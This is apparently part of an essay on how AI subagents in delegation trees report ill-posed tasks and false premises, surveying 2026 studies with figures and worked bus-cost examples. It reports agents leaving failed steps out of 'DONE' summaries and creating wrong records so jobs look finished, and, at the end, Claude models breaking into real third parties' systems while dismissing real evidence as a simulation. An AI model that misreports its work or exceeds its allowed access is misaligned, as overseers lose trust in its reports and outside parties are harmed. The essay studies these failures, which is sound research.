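Longer messages are one drawback. A standard paragraph explaining the four reply forms might add 100 words to each subcall, or about 437,000 words across a tree of 4,368 subcalls. That is practical with present-day models, and it doesn't count against Christiano's limit on the number of different queries because the paragraph is always the same. Clarifications do count, because they lengthen the part of the message that varies. For example, "What does an electric bus cost?" has six words, while a version that specifies purchase, energy and repairs over 15 years has more than twice as many.

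Exchanges can also loop. One subcall proposes that, before comparing bus prices, the parent ask how many buses the depot can charge. The parent accepts, and the next subcall replies that the answer depends on which bus the city buys, so the parent should compare the buses first. Each proposal is reasonable, but the second subcall is stateless and has no record of the first exchange. Vaniver, in a comment on paulfchristiano's post about HCH, suggests passing down the whole chain of questions in case some depend on each other in a circle. A budget would end this loop but wouldn't reveal that the two questions have to be answered together.

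Needless flags may be a bigger problem. Suppose 2 percent of the 4,368 subtasks are faulty, and subcalls flag 80 percent of the faulty ones and 5 percent of the sound ones. That produces about 70 correct flags and 214 false ones, so three in four flags are wrong. Parents have to check them all, and if they learn from experience that most flags are wrong, they may start ignoring the correct ones too. If subcalls flagged only 1 percent of the sound subtasks, there would be about 43 false flags, and most flags would be correct.

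A model trained on a tree's answers may also not learn to flag faulty questions. Christiano and colleagues use distillation, which trains their model to reproduce the tree's final answers in one step. If none of the training questions are faulty, the answers contain no flags for the model to imitate. Even if a subcall flags a problem, the person may repair the subquestion and then write an ordinary answer, and the training example keeps only the original question and that answer.

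Rare flags are also easy to lose. Suppose one question in 1,000 is faulty and people flag half of those. A set of 100,000 examples then contains 50 flags, and a model that never flags anything still matches the kind of reply people gave 99.95 percent of the time.

Ought's plan for automation partly avoids this because it records each action in a workspace, including replies between workers, so a question sent to a parent would itself be an example. Ought also wants its imitators to abstain when they can't predict what a person would do, but that is a different skill from spotting a bad question. If most people would answer the question about the depot fire without objecting, an imitator can confidently predict that and has no reason to abstain.

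Imitation is also only part of Christiano's plan. Zhu explains that an overseer would reward each new model for good behaviour and train it to ask whenever it is unsure what the overseer would approve of. This would teach a model about ill-posed subtasks only if its training included some. Developers could create them by taking sound questions and adding an imaginary fire or removing the number of buses, then reward the model for pointing out the fault. They would also need to include plenty of sound questions, so that the model doesn't learn to flag everything, and to test it on kinds of faults that they left out of training.

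## Do AI subagents report problems upward when they can?

Current protocols let a subagent ask a question, but the subagent has to notice that it needs to ask, and the orchestrator has to respond sensibly. In one of two experiments from autumn 2026, subagents could pause mid-job, ask for changes and carry on with everything they had learned. In the other, each subagent began with only its question and returned only its answer, which is much closer to a stateless subcall.

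### Subagents that can pause and ask

An orchestrator usually gives a subagent a task, background, tools and a step limit, and can't change any of these until the subagent finishes. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Agentic Orchestration*, calculate how long a problem then goes uncorrected. If a subagent works for H steps and something goes wrong at a random moment, the orchestrator must wait an average of H/2 steps before it can intervene, and the chance that it can intervene within d steps is d/H. For a subagent with 30 steps, the average delay is 15 steps and the chance of help within three steps is 10 percent.

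POrchestra lets a subagent pause at any step and send the orchestrator a message with three parts: status, request and evidence. The status describes what the subagent has done and what is in its way. The request describes the change the subagent wants, which may concern the task, the background, the tools or the number of steps. The evidence consists of relevant tool results. The orchestrator can then revise the assignment or end it. After a revision, the same subagent resumes with its full history and a note of what has changed. The design draws on Galbraith's work on information in organisations.

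In one example, an orchestrator had to find which of 30 postal codes had the lowest property crime rate and save the loft apartments there. After looking up 18 of the codes, it told a subagent to look up the other 12 and compare all 30, but left out the first 18 figures. The subagent found that the lowest of its 12 was 12.17 and reported that it couldn't tell whether this was the lowest overall. One of the missing figures was 3.44, so a subagent that used only the figures it had would have saved the wrong apartments.

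Another subagent took longer to ask for help. It needed the population of Greenland as listed on Wikipedia on 1 January 2021, and it made more than 20 searches and read the current page before asking for a way to see old versions. The orchestrator gave it a tool for running code and explained how to use it for this task, and the subagent found the figure on its next attempt.

Feng and colleagues tested POrchestra on three sets of tasks. GAIA consists of research questions that require web searches and other tools. GAIA2 simulates a person's email, calendar and other apps, which can change while the agent is working. SWE-Bench Verified consists of real software problems. The table shows the percentage of tasks POrchestra completed with each of three models as subagents, and the best rival system's result in brackets.

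| Tasks | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (165) | 71.5 (63.6) | 78.2 (76.4) | 77.6 (75.2) |
| GAIA2 (128) | 47.7 (39.8) | 53.9 (46.9) | 55.5 (44.5) |
| SWE-Bench Verified (100) | 71 (70) | 77 (76) | 79 (78) |

The lead in software is one problem out of 100, which could easily be luck. The lead on GAIA2 is more convincing, since with DeepSeek-V4-Flash it is 11 percentage points, or 14 tasks. It also makes sense that asking helps most where an email can arrive halfway through a task and change what the user needs. With two of the three models, the best alternative on GAIA2 was a single agent with no subagents, so ordinary delegation did worse there than no delegation.

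Feng and colleagues tested whether it matters who starts the conversation by comparing subagents that could ask for help with two alternatives. In one, the orchestrator stepped in only when a subagent finished or hit an error. In the other, called polling, it stepped in every 5, 10 or 20 steps. The researchers took tools away from subagents at random moments. Subagents that could ask for help recovered in 92 percent of cases, after an average delay of 1.67 steps. More frequent polling led to more and faster recoveries, but it cost more.

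On the full GAIA2 tasks, frequent polling helped when the user's requirements changed, but it could also interrupt subagents that were doing fine and lower overall success. Waiting for errors worked badly because many problems don't produce any.

The messages saved more than they cost. On GAIA2 they made up about 9 percent of POrchestra's costs, but its total cost was 40 percent lower than that of AOrchestra, a similar system that can change course only after a subagent finishes. On GAIA they made up about a third of POrchestra's costs, and its total was 11 percent lower than AOrchestra's.

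A paused POrchestra subagent keeps its working state, so none of this tests stateless calls. The subagent with the postal codes still had its 12 figures when the other 18 arrived, whereas a fresh subcall would have had to find them in a note or look them up again. AOrchestra's subagents can neither ask nor keep their history, so the comparison with AOrchestra doesn't separate the benefits of the two.

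The 92 percent figure also comes from cases where a tool was missing, which is unusually easy for a subagent to notice, and the subagent's instructions explained when to ask and what to write. POrchestra also ran only one subagent at a time, so no orchestrator had to deal with 16 requests at once.

### Subagents that return only an answer

Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delegation*, gave models questions that ask for several unrelated facts, such as the release years of five books, the growth rates of four economies, the ages of Nobel laureates or the launch years of products. Some of the facts predated the end of the models' training data, so a model might already know them, and others were too recent to be in that data.

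A single agent searched the web itself. In the delegated versions, the orchestrator couldn't search, but it could send items to subagents running on the same model. Each subagent started with only its item and a search tool, and the orchestrator saw only its final answer. The orchestrator had to delegate every item under forced delegation, but under optional delegation it could answer from memory when it judged that sufficient. These are the average scores across four models, where 1 means every answer was right.

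| | Older facts | Recent facts |
|---|---|---|
| No web access | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| Single agent | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Optional delegation | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Forced delegation | 0.77 | 0.66 |

Delegation made little difference on facts the models might already know, but lowered scores by about ten percentage points on recent ones. The effect varied widely by model. On recent growth rates, GPT-5 scored 0.89 alone, 0.43 with optional delegation and 0.35 with forced delegation. The Qwen model, however, did better with forced delegation than alone in six of eight comparisons. All four models date from 2025, and stronger ones may lose less by delegating.

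Many of the errors began before the subagent was called. The questions about books gave titles without saying that they were books, so orchestrators often guessed what a title referred to and included the guess in the subagent's question. One question was about *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez, but GPT-5 asked its subagent when the Lord Huron song of the same name was released. The subagent correctly answered 2015. It had no reason to object, because the question it received was clear and had a true answer.

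GPT-5 guessed well about familiar books. When it was forced to delegate and added what kind of work a title was, it was right 93 percent of the time for older books but only 6 percent for books from 2026.

With another 2026 novel, *The Calamity Club*, the subagent did have grounds to object. GPT-5 asked it for the release year of a film with that title. The book appeared in its search results three times, yet the subagent guessed 1913, and the orchestrator used that as its final answer. The subagent could have written "I can't find such a film, but there is a new novel", because its reply was free text, although its instructions didn't mention objections. The example doesn't show whether the subagent missed the connection or saw it and answered anyway. The NTSB had the same uncertainty about silent first officers.

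### Failures that the orchestrator never hears about

Websites often block automated visitors. Stojanovska and her co-authors found that single agents still answered 73 percent of the affected questions correctly, compared with 54 percent under forced delegation and 52 percent under optional delegation. The affected questions differed between setups, so some of the gap may come from harder questions. But a single agent sees the block and can try another site, whereas an orchestrator may not know anything went wrong. One orchestrator told a subagent to use the World Bank's website, which blocked the visit. The subagent didn't report this, and the orchestrator's further requests met the same block.

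The obvious remedy is to tell subagents to report such failures. Stojanovska and colleagues tried this with the questions about economic growth by asking subagents to list every page they couldn't open.

| Model and delegation | Score before | Score with failure reports |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, optional | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5, forced | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| GPT-OSS, optional | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| GPT-OSS, forced | 0.73 | 0.64 |

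The reports seem to have helped GPT-5 a little and made GPT-OSS worse. GPT-5 still scored far below the 0.89 it reached alone. Each score comes from only 30 questions, and three of the four new scores fall within the margin of error of the old ones. It is also unclear why GPT-OSS would do worse, though perhaps its orchestrator treated a failed page visit as a reason to doubt an answer the subagent had found elsewhere. The safest conclusion is that adding a sentence to the instructions doesn't recover most of the lost score.

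Agents in a simulated company also left failures out of their reports. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulated a company with 11 agents in six departments. Each agent had its own role and permissions, so it had to pass on work it wasn't allowed to do. The agents kept their memory throughout a task. The best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, completed 62 percent of 300 tasks. Strong models often performed more than 80 percent of the individual roles correctly, but one mistake could spoil the whole task.

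In one case, an agent running on GPT-5.4 had to send an email, create a calendar event and then ask a colleague to update an article. It entered an email address instead of the calendar's name, and the system returned an error saying that no such calendar existed. The agent carried on with the other steps. Its final summary began with "DONE" and described the email and the article but left out the calendar. The agent could have reported the error, and it had no reputation to protect by omitting it.

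Agents also created faulty records instead of reporting that they were stuck. Some that had to update an existing record searched for it incorrectly, found nothing and created a new one. This left a wrong record in the database and made the job look finished. A human clerk could have said "I can't find that record", and someone would have corrected the search.

Agents sometimes received tasks they couldn't do because, for example, a colleague hadn't passed on an article's text or had handed over work before it was ready. The agent in charge of the company's knowledge base did its part correctly in 64 percent of the tasks that started with it, but in only 46 percent of those that started elsewhere. The tasks also differed, so its later position in the chain may not be the only reason for the gap.

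In a separate group of tasks, agents had to approve or reject requests and could reply that a request lacked required documents. Yu and colleagues deleted necessary details from some requests to see whether the agents would notice. The best model got 80 percent of single-step cases right, but no model exceeded 40 percent on multi-step cases. These scores cover every kind of decision, so they don't measure how often agents recognised an incomplete request.

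### How sure does a model have to be before it acts?

A model with doubts must decide whether they are serious enough to report. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) measured how eight models make this choice. The models made yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a hotel guest would cancel or a lender would approve a loan, then chose whether to act on each prediction or escalate to a human. They weren't subagents reporting to an orchestrator, but the decision is much the same.

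By the earlier rule for asking, if a wrong decision costs R times as much as escalating and the human always settles the matter, the model should act only when its chance of being right is at least

1 − 1/R.

If a mistake costs four times as much as escalating, for example, that is 75 percent.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told the models how accurate a simple statistical rule was in cases like the one at hand. They varied this figure and estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half of its cases.

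| Model | Accuracy at which it escalates half of its cases |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% |

A threshold above 100 percent means that, by this estimate, the model would escalate most cases even if the rule were never wrong. None of these thresholds is a mistake in itself, because the models weren't given the cost of an error. But if escalating costs 1 and an error costs 4, both GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano would usually make the more costly choice in some cases. When the rule is right 60 percent of the time, GPT-5-mini would usually act, at an expected cost of 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. When the rule is right 85 percent of the time, GPT-5-nano would usually escalate, although acting would have an expected cost of only 0.15 × 4 = 0.6.

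Both models come from OpenAI, and a model's size didn't predict its threshold. A developer who replaces one subagent model with another could therefore get far more or far fewer reports with the same instructions. If the orchestrator is already near its limit, the choice of model could matter as much as the number of subagents.

The models also misjudged their own accuracy. When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju left out the accuracy figure, the models' escalation rates suggested overconfidence in 201 of 304 comparisons. GPT-5-mini seemed well calibrated on average, with an estimated accuracy of 80 percent and an actual accuracy of 78 percent. But it underestimated its accuracy by 38 percentage points in one group of loan cases and overestimated it by 27 points in one group of comments it had to classify as toxic or harmless.

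It is easier to correct how a model weighs the penalties for mistakes and escalation. This table shows how often two models made the choice with the lower penalty when a mistake was penalized four times as heavily as escalating.

| What the researchers changed | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Stated the cost of a mistake | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Allowed more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
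| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Qwen3.5-9B improved substantially only with both changes, presumably because it needed both the costs and the extra reasoning to do the calculation.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then trained Qwen3.5-9B on examples that worked out the expected cost step by step. After that it almost always chose correctly, even on a task about film ratings that it had not trained on. But it relied on an accuracy figure in the prompt. Without one, it made up a figure, usually between 75 and 85 percent, and only about 84 percent of its decisions were right. When a mistake cost four times as much as escalating, that fell to between 48 and 68 percent. The model had learned to use a given chance of error, but not to estimate that chance itself. A subagent would need to make that estimate, because nobody tells it how likely its question is to be about the wrong thing.

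### Confident mistakes

A system can also escalate without the model reporting a problem. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026), a separate program tracks how certain a small model is about each word of its answer and estimates the chance that the final answer will be right. If the estimate falls too low, a larger model takes over partway through the answer.

Shaikh proves a limit on how much bad estimates can cost. Suppose the program hands over at the point where finishing the answer and handing it over have the same expected cost. The extra cost of bad estimates is then, on average, at most

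L × average error in the estimate,

where L is the cost of a wrong answer. If a wrong answer costs ten hours and the estimates are off by 0.2 on average, the system loses at most two hours per task. A cleverer rule for when to hand over can't make up for an estimate that is wrong.

The estimates are worst when the model is confidently wrong. In a simulation, Shaikh made some of the small model's failures look like successes. With none disguised, the small model handed over 47 percent of its tasks and the system got 95.2 percent right. With 30 percent of the failures disguised, the small model handed over only 37 percent, although it needed just as much help, and the system got 85.7 percent right. The direction of this result follows from how Shaikh built the simulation, so the sizes of the changes are more informative, though they may differ with real models.

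A test with two real models found the same difficulty on a smaller scale. The small model solved 62.3 percent of 257 programming tasks and the larger one 80.9 percent. With handovers, the pair solved 74.7 percent while producing about as many tokens (pieces of text) as the small model did alone, though the larger model's tokens cost more. But for a long stretch in the middle of its answers, the small model's uncertainty was a poor predictor of success, because it was low for some wrong answers and high for some correct ones.

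Escalation was also limited by what the larger model could solve. Of the 97 tasks that the small model failed, the larger one solved 54, so even perfect reporting would have left the other 43 unsolved.

### What orchestrators do with replies

In *Lost in Delegation*, orchestrators questioned or rejected only about 0.2 to 0.3 percent of correct answers from subagents. In one case, a GPT-OSS subagent correctly reported that the novel *A Gathering of Shadows* came out in 2016, but the orchestrator wrote "Subagent is wrong" because it recalled the year as 2022.

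Far more often, they sent the same task out again without comment, which Stojanovska and colleagues call re-delegation. They did this after 6.4 percent of correct answers about older facts and 8.8 percent of those about recent ones. GPT-5 re-delegated up to 54 percent of its tasks on older growth rates. Asking a second subagent can be worthwhile, especially on an unfamiliar subject, but it runs on the same model and has no information about the first, so it may well visit the same blocked website or make the same mistake.

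An orchestrator that receives only an answer, such as "2016", has few ways to check it. The results for POrchestra suggest that including evidence helps. When Feng and colleagues removed one part of the subagents' messages at a time, success on GAIA2 fell in each case, and it fell most when they removed the evidence. An orchestrator that can see the search result doesn't have to repeat the search to decide whether to accept the subagent's answer.

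Success on GAIA2 also depended on what the orchestrator could change. Success fell by 10.2 percentage points when the orchestrator could not revise the task, 7.8 when it could not add background, 7.1 when it could not change the tools and 6.3 when it could not allow more steps. The ability to revise the task therefore mattered most, and it is also what an ill-posed subtask calls for, since extra steps don't help a subagent that is working on the wrong thing.

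But an orchestrator may not know the answer when a subagent asks for help. One subagent had to find an article on an academic writing website and asked for clues about which site it was. The orchestrator suggested academic-writing.org without checking it. The site belonged to an essay-writing service, and the subagent wasted its next searches there before the task ran out of time. Like the flight engineer at Tenerife, the subagent had asked a good question and received a confident guess.

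Reports can also improve later assignments. Feng and colleagues used subagents' requests to train a small orchestrator, Qwen3.5-9B. A model first judged whether each request revealed a mistake in the original assignment, such as the forgotten crime rates, rather than something like a user's change of mind. If there was a mistake, the model wrote a hint, such as "include the figures you already have". The orchestrator then learned to make the decisions it would have made if it had seen the hint.

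With the hints, the trained orchestrator completed 49.2 percent of the GAIA2 tasks, compared with 46.1 percent when it learned only from successful runs. On GAIA the figures were 77.9 and 76.1 percent. These small gains come from information that most systems discard. Toyota's team leaders do something similar when they look for the cause of a worker's call. The training did not change the subagents' models, so it did not make them better at asking.

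### Where a report gets lost

A report corrects a bad subtask only if the subagent notices the problem, mentions it and gets a useful response. Suppose subagents notice half of all faulty assignments, report 60 percent of those they notice, and get a useful response to 80 percent of their reports. Then

0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.24,

so about one faulty assignment in four gets corrected. If they reported everything they noticed, the share would rise to 40 percent. The other 60 percent would need subagents that notice more or orchestrators that respond better.

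A good reporting channel helps most with obvious faults. POrchestra's subagents could detect at once that they had lost a tool, so they mainly needed a way to report it and keep their work while they waited. The missing calendar was just as obvious, but the subagent left it out of its reply. In such cases, developers needn't rely on a subagent's honesty or attention, because a program could automatically attach every error message to the reply, and the orchestrator would at least have the chance to read it.

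That wouldn't have helped with the song, which produced no error. The orchestrator had a list of five titles, all books, but couldn't search. Its subagent could search but had only one title and a wrong description of it. Each had part of the evidence that something was wrong, but neither knew enough to ask the other for the rest. A single GPT-5 agent with both the list and the search tool scored 0.91 on recent books, compared with 0.60 under forced delegation and 0.52 under optional delegation.

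## What happens after a subcall answers a question with a false premise?

If a subagent correctly dates the wrong song, anyone who knows the novel can spot the mistake in the final answer. But in a tree with several levels, a reply may go through two or three calculations before it reaches the root, the call at the top. By then the result no longer shows what question the subcall received.

### How the fire gets into the total

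Suppose the council will choose diesel or electric buses, whichever cost less over 15 years. The root delegates the total cost of diesel to another call. That call finds that maintenance costs $2.4 million a year, but assumes that part of this is a temporary effect of a 2021 depot fire. To exclude that part, it sends a subcall the question, "How much did diesel maintenance costs rise after the 2021 depot fire?"

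| Call | What it has | What it does | What it sends up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subcall | The question and the city's accounts | Compares maintenance costs before and after the supposed fire | "$400,000 a year" |
| Parent | The reply and all the other diesel costs | Leaves out $400,000 a year as temporary | "Diesel: $118 million over 15 years" |
| Root | The totals for diesel and electric buses | Compares $118 million with $121 million | "Keep the diesel buses" |

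There was no fire, and costs rose because the buses are wearing out. The extra $400,000 a year will therefore continue, which adds $6 million over 15 years. Diesel really costs $124 million, so the electric buses are cheaper.

Each step looks sound to the worker who takes it. The subcall had to report a rise but not explain it, and the accounts do show one of $400,000. The parent takes the precise figure as confirmation of the fire, because a subcall that found no sign of one would presumably have said so. Leaving temporary costs out of a 15-year forecast is also good practice. The root gets two totals in the same format and chooses the lower. Checking each calculation against the information that worker had would reveal no mistake.

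The word "fire" appears only in the subcall's question and the parent's working. If the parent had reported "$118 million, leaving out costs caused by the 2021 fire", anyone on the council who knows the depot could have caught the mistake.

Some false premises don't change the final decision. If the electric buses had cost $140 million, the council would have kept its diesel buses with or without the extra $6 million.

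### How the risk grows with the number of questions

Suppose a share f of subquestions has a false premise, and subcalls catch a share d of those. The chance that a particular subquestion has a false premise that nobody catches is f(1 − d). In a tree with n subquestions, the chance that every one is either sound or caught is therefore

(1 − f(1 − d))ⁿ.

The table gives this chance when 2 percent of subquestions have a false premise.

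| Share caught | 16 subquestions | 100 subquestions | 4,368 subquestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 13% | Practically zero |
| 43% | 83% | 32% | Practically zero |
| 59% | 88% | 44% | Practically zero |
| 90% | 97% | 82% | 0.02% |
| 99% | 99.7% | 98% | 42% |

The last column is for the tree with three levels of subcalls and 16 subcalls per parent. Even if its subcalls catch 99 percent of false premises, the chance that at least one gets through is above 50 percent.

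The formula assumes that the subquestions are independent, which they wouldn't be in practice. A parent that assumes the fire happened may mention it in several questions. Suppose 100 subquestions come from ten parents, and each parent has a 2 percent chance of making a false assumption that it includes in all ten of its questions. On average, 2 percent of subquestions are faulty, as before, but the chance that none are is 82 percent rather than 13 percent. One warning might also be enough for a parent to correct all ten. If each subcall had an independent 43 percent chance of detecting the mistake, at least one of the ten would detect it 99.6 percent of the time. But the subcalls are probably copies of the same model, so if one has no information about the depot, the others won't either.

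The formula also counts every uncaught false premise as a failure, even one that doesn't affect the root's answer. If only one in four would change that answer, a tree with 100 subquestions and a 43 percent catch rate has a 75 percent chance of avoiding an error at the root, rather than 32 percent.

The 2 percent is only an example. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, classified 100 questions that real users had asked a chatbot and found a false premise in about 13 percent. At that rate, even if 90 percent of false premises were caught, a tree with 100 subquestions would have a 27 percent chance of having every false premise corrected or containing none. Subquestions may contain fewer false premises because the parent has just been working on the subject, but orchestrators also add mistaken assumptions of their own.

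### How often do models catch the defect?

The 43 percent in the table is the best result from *HopRefusalBench* (Xie, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which tested ten models on 889 unanswerable questions. Each question needed two to five steps of reasoning, and one step was defective. That step had a false premise in 486 questions, asked for something unknowable in 317, and left out necessary information in 86. It came at the start, in the middle or at the end of the chain.

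The models could search a stored copy of Wikipedia up to eight times. A model succeeded if it declined to answer, corrected the question or asked for clarification, and gave the right reason for doing so. These are the results for six of the ten models.

| Model | Objected for the right reason | Answered as if the question were sound | Ran out of searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 42.9% | 50.6% | 4.6% |
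| Qwen3.6-35B | 29.5% | 59.8% | 6.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 26.8% | 46.7% | 23.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 25.2% | 72.7% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 17.0% | 35.1% | 47.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 13.8% | 35.5% | 50.4% |

The 42.9 percent covers all three kinds of defect. On false premises alone, the same model reached 59 percent, which is the fairer figure to use in the formula. In a tree, running out of searches is also less harmful than answering, because an empty reply shows the parent call that something went wrong, whereas GPT-5.4 usually returned a usable answer with no sign of a problem.

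Every model did best when the defect came at the end of the question. Qwen3.5-397B objected correctly to 55 percent of those questions, compared with 31 percent when the defect was in the middle and 30 percent when it was at the start. Xie and colleagues suggest that a plausible continuation hides an earlier defect. When the defect comes last, there is nothing further to look up. For example, one question asks for the most valuable team in the league where Bo Jackson currently plays. Jackson retired in the 1990s, but the rest of the question still looks answerable because a league has a most valuable team.

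The position of the defect itself seems to matter. Models did much worse when the defect was in the middle of the question than when it was at the end, even though false premises, the easiest defects to catch, made up 59 percent of both groups. False premises made up a smaller share of the questions with a defect at the start, so the mix of defects might have affected the results for that group.

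### Why searching can make things worse

With a search tool, models got wrong 20 to 67 percent of the questions they had correctly objected to without one, depending on the model. Searching corrected only 4 to 17 percent of their other replies. Nine of the ten models did worse overall with search.

Without searching, Kimi-K2.5 pointed out that Bo Jackson no longer plays. With the search tool, it found that he is an ambassador for the Chicago White Sox, took that to mean he was on the team, and named the most valuable team in the league. A search based on a false premise often returns a related fact that is true. A subcall that looks up the depot fire and finds a repair bill from 2021 could make the same mistake.

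GPT-5.4 received a question about the first number-one pop hit by the scientist who wrote the *Principia Mathematica*. Its first search returned enough information to identify the scientist as Isaac Newton, who had no pop hits. It generated another 15,248 tokens, switched from Newton to Olivia Newton-John, and gave the release date of her song "Magic".

The ten models did worst on underspecified questions, correctly objecting to between 1 and 12 percent of them. There were only 86 such questions, so the best score represents ten correct replies. A search result can contradict a false premise, but it can't show that a word is missing, and models tend to fill in a likely meaning. One question asked which criteria "we" had to meet when adopting the euro instead of the pound. Qwen3.5-397B took "we" to mean Britain, which never adopted the euro. Its search then found documents about the euro's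 entry criteria, which made its guess look well founded.

When models objected, they gave the right reason 85 to 98 percent of the time. Xie and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is committing to a reply that doesn't answer the question. The 85 to 98 percent figure alone isn't enough to establish this, because it leaves out models that answered without noticing a defect. Better evidence is that in 16 to 42 percent of runs where a search result had already exposed the defect, the model kept searching and then answered anyway.

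The test probably underestimates what a careful system could do. Xie and colleagues switched off the models' thinking modes and didn't tell them that a question might be faulty. They also found problems in nine of the 89 questions they checked by hand. But more reasoning may not help much. In AbstentionBench, an earlier collection of tests that they cite, training models to reason did not reliably make them better at declining to answer.

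These were also single agents that worked through a whole chain, not trees. Splitting the chain could help, because a subcall asked only "Which team does Bo Jackson currently play for?" has no plausible continuation to distract it. Shorter chains were also easier, with Qwen3.5-397B objecting correctly to 52 percent of the two-step questions but only 35 percent of the five-step ones. But splitting helps only if the doubtful step becomes its own question, and the parent assumed the fire in a question about costs instead of asking whether there had been one.

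*MultiHoax* (Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi, 2025) tested how six models handled a similar problem early in 2025. It gave them 700 multi-step questions with false premises and four possible replies to each, one of which was "I do not know". Claude Sonnet 3.5 did best by choosing that reply 46 percent of the time, though another Claude model had helped to write the questions. GPT-4o chose it 23 percent of the time, slightly below the 25 percent expected from random guessing. The researchers then asked models why they had chosen it, and the highest score for giving false information in the question as the reason, rather than a lack of knowledge, was 26 percent.

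When a subcall doesn't answer a question, its reason affects what the parent does next. The parent can drop the question after "There was no fire" but may send it to another subcall after "I don't know".

### Comparing two routes to an answer

Splitting a question can also help expose an error. Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, had nine models answer 1,433 questions from memory, once directly and once in steps. In one version, each step was a separate call that included neither the original question nor the other steps, much like a stateless subcall. If the direct and stepwise answers disagreed, the system replied "I don't know".

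Working in steps often made weaker models more accurate, but it didn't help the strongest models much, and GPT-5.1 did worse with isolated steps on five of six question sets. Disagreement between the direct and stepwise answers was still a useful warning of error. Rejecting answers when the two disagreed worked better than asking the model "Are you sure?" in 17 of the 18 comparisons reported for three representative models, judged by how many wrong answers were rejected and how many rejections were justified. The exception was GPT-5.1 on a question set where its direct and stepwise answers tended to contain the same mistakes.

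Madhwal and colleagues tested for gaps in knowledge, using sound questions and steps they had checked by hand, but their method should also catch some false premises. A single call that estimated the cost of diesel directly from the accounts would have no reason to mention a fire and might arrive at about $124 million. The conflict with the tree's $118 million would then show that something was wrong. This wouldn't work if the council itself had asked about the fire, because both routes would start from the same false premise. The question must also be small enough for one call to answer, and people build trees for questions that are too large for that. The version with isolated steps used almost six times as many tokens as a direct answer.

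### Checks that reject true premises

Developers could instead have a model list a question's assumptions and check each one. Wang and colleagues compared several methods of this kind and found that the ones that caught more false premises generally did worse on ordinary questions. The checkers tended to reject any assumption they couldn't prove.

With web search, Gemini 3 Flash rejected 93.7 percent of the false premises in one set of questions but accepted only 76.3 percent of the true ones. On questions about cancer, it rejected 96 percent of the false premises but accepted only 31 percent of the true ones. A checker that can't open the depot's incident log may well reject the premise that there was a fire, whether or not there was one.

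If a tree has 100 subquestions, two of which have a false premise, and its checker performs as Gemini 3 Flash did on the first set, the checker will usually catch both. It will also reject about 23 of the 98 sound questions, so more than nine in ten of its rejections will be wrong.

Wang and colleagues estimated that if 13 percent of questions had a false premise, answering directly, with no special check, would give the best answers overall. Their estimate gives equal weight to wrongly accepting a premise and wrongly rejecting one, but in a tree one error can do much more harm than the other. A needless objection may lead the parent to make one more call, while a missed false premise can change the council's decision. Using the first set's figures, if 2 percent of questions have a false premise, the check is worthwhile when missing one is at least 12 times as harmful as a needless objection.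 At 13 percent, missing one needs to be only about 1.7 times as harmful. These ratios leave out the cost of running the check and assume that an unchecked subcall would catch no false premises.

A parent could therefore check only the premises that would change its result. For example, it could calculate the total with and without the $400,000 a year, and ask a subcall whether there was a fire only if its choice of bus depends on that amount.

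### Why models answer by default

Developers usually judge models by tests that reward an answer and give nothing for an objection. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain that guessing scores higher on average on such tests whenever the guess has any chance of being right. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and none for anything else, a model with a 10 percent chance of being right averages 0.1 points by guessing and zero by saying "I don't know" or asking for clarification.

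In a review of ten popular tests, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but perhaps less than it gave a mediocre answer containing errors. Developers who want to rank highly therefore have a reason to train their models to answer every question.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that raters often prefer confident answers to hedged ones. If developers train a model to earn high ratings, it can learn to sound sure when it isn't.

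Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state how confident a model must be before it answers. If the threshold is t, a correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model that is right with probability p then expects to score

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

by answering, which is above zero only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75 percent, a wrong answer costs three points, so a model that is 60 percent sure would lose 0.6 points on average by answering.

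This would discourage bluffing, but it wouldn't by itself teach a model to object to the premise about the depot fire. The subcall may be 99 percent sure, correctly, that costs rose by $400,000. If the test's answer key also has $400,000, the model gets full marks for answering. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of an error leaves out cases that depend on information outside the question and the reply. Tests, like training, would have to include some faulty questions.

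### When the instructions contain the false premise

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents from 2026 in which several Claude models acted on a false statement in their instructions. The models had to find a secret on a fictional company's computer and were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. In each incident, a model broke into real third parties' systems.

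Two of the four models, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model, reasoned that the internet they had reached was a simulation. When Mythos 5 found a number of real internet domains, it explained away this strong evidence to the contrary by describing its surroundings as an elaborate simulation.

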